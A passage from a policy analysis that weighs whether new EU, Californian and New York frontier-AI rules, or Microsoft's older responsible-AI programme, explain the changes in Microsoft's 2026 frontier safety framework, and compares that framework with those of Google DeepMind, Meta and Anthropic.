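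The list of dangers is nearly as good evidence of the code's influence. The code names four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Microsoft's first framework covered two of them, plus autonomy, and its second covers all four. If the additions had come from years of experience, Microsoft might have made them before the code was final, or at least included a few dangers that the code doesn't name.

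Other companies made similar changes. By the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's framework covered both manipulation and misalignment (a model's pursuit of goals its developers didn't intend). Stelling and colleagues had found no mention of loss of control in Meta's framework, but by mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute credited Meta with provisions on it. Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta have very different histories of AI ethics, so a shared cause is more likely than three separate ones. Law is the obvious candidate, though more capable models and the example of competitors would have the same effect.

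The law also weakened Microsoft's promises in one respect. The company used to review its framework every six months and now does so once a year, the minimum the rules require. It is less clear that the law explains the longer gap between deeper assessments. The European code calls for a new report on a company's most capable models at least every six months, but exempts models that haven't changed.

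The published framework also falls short of the code on risk tiers. According to the passage that METR reproduces, signatories must define "measurable" tiers for each severe risk they identify, and at least one tier must be a level that the model has not yet reached. Microsoft's published framework has no tiers for loss of control or manipulation. The company may have given the AI Office more than it has published, since the code doesn't require it to make its whole framework public. If it hasn't, it has adopted the code's list of dangers but can't yet meet the code's requirements for two of them.

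The legal explanation also has a weakness, because a company that cared only about avoiding fines could have waited longer to revise its framework. When Microsoft revised its own, none of the MAI models it had released was clearly large enough for any of the three regimes to apply, and New York's law was almost a year from taking effect. Microsoft was preparing for rules that would affect its later models. The framework's definition of scope will also cover future laws without another revision, such as one that the Future of Life Institute says is on the way in Illinois.

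### Does an older programme speed up compliance?

Defenders of the older programme can accept that the law caused the revision and still argue that experience made it easier. Hutson and Crampton, for example, wrote that early investment had positioned Microsoft well for new regulation. This is plausible because a company with an inventory of its AI systems, trained reviewers and a habit of keeping records has less to build when a regulator asks for documents.

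An example from 2023 supports the early-process explanation. Before that year's AI Safety Summit, the British government asked leading developers to describe their policies in nine areas, including how they would handle increasingly capable models. Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) described policies already in place and fitted all nine areas into the US National Institute of Standards and Technology scheme that the company used for its other AI risks. But other developers also answered the request, including some with much younger programmes.

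The high marks for audit and whistleblowing are better evidence, because outsiders awarded them and the procedures were older than the framework. California's law now requires large developers to give employees an anonymous way to report dangers. Microsoft already had one, and it had little left to do on either audit or whistleblowing.

The public record contains no example of Microsoft's older programme helping it respond to a frontier rule before its competitors did. The final European code came out in July 2025. Google DeepMind published its expanded framework that September, and Anthropic, then four years old, issued a separate document on legal compliance in December. Microsoft's revision followed in February 2026, seven months after the code and a month after California's law took effect. Microsoft had less reason to hurry than either company because none of its models was clearly covered,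 so the delay doesn't prove that its programme was slow.

Publication dates also don't show whether Microsoft needed fewer people or made fewer mistakes than a company starting from nothing. It may have, but it has released no figures that would confirm this.
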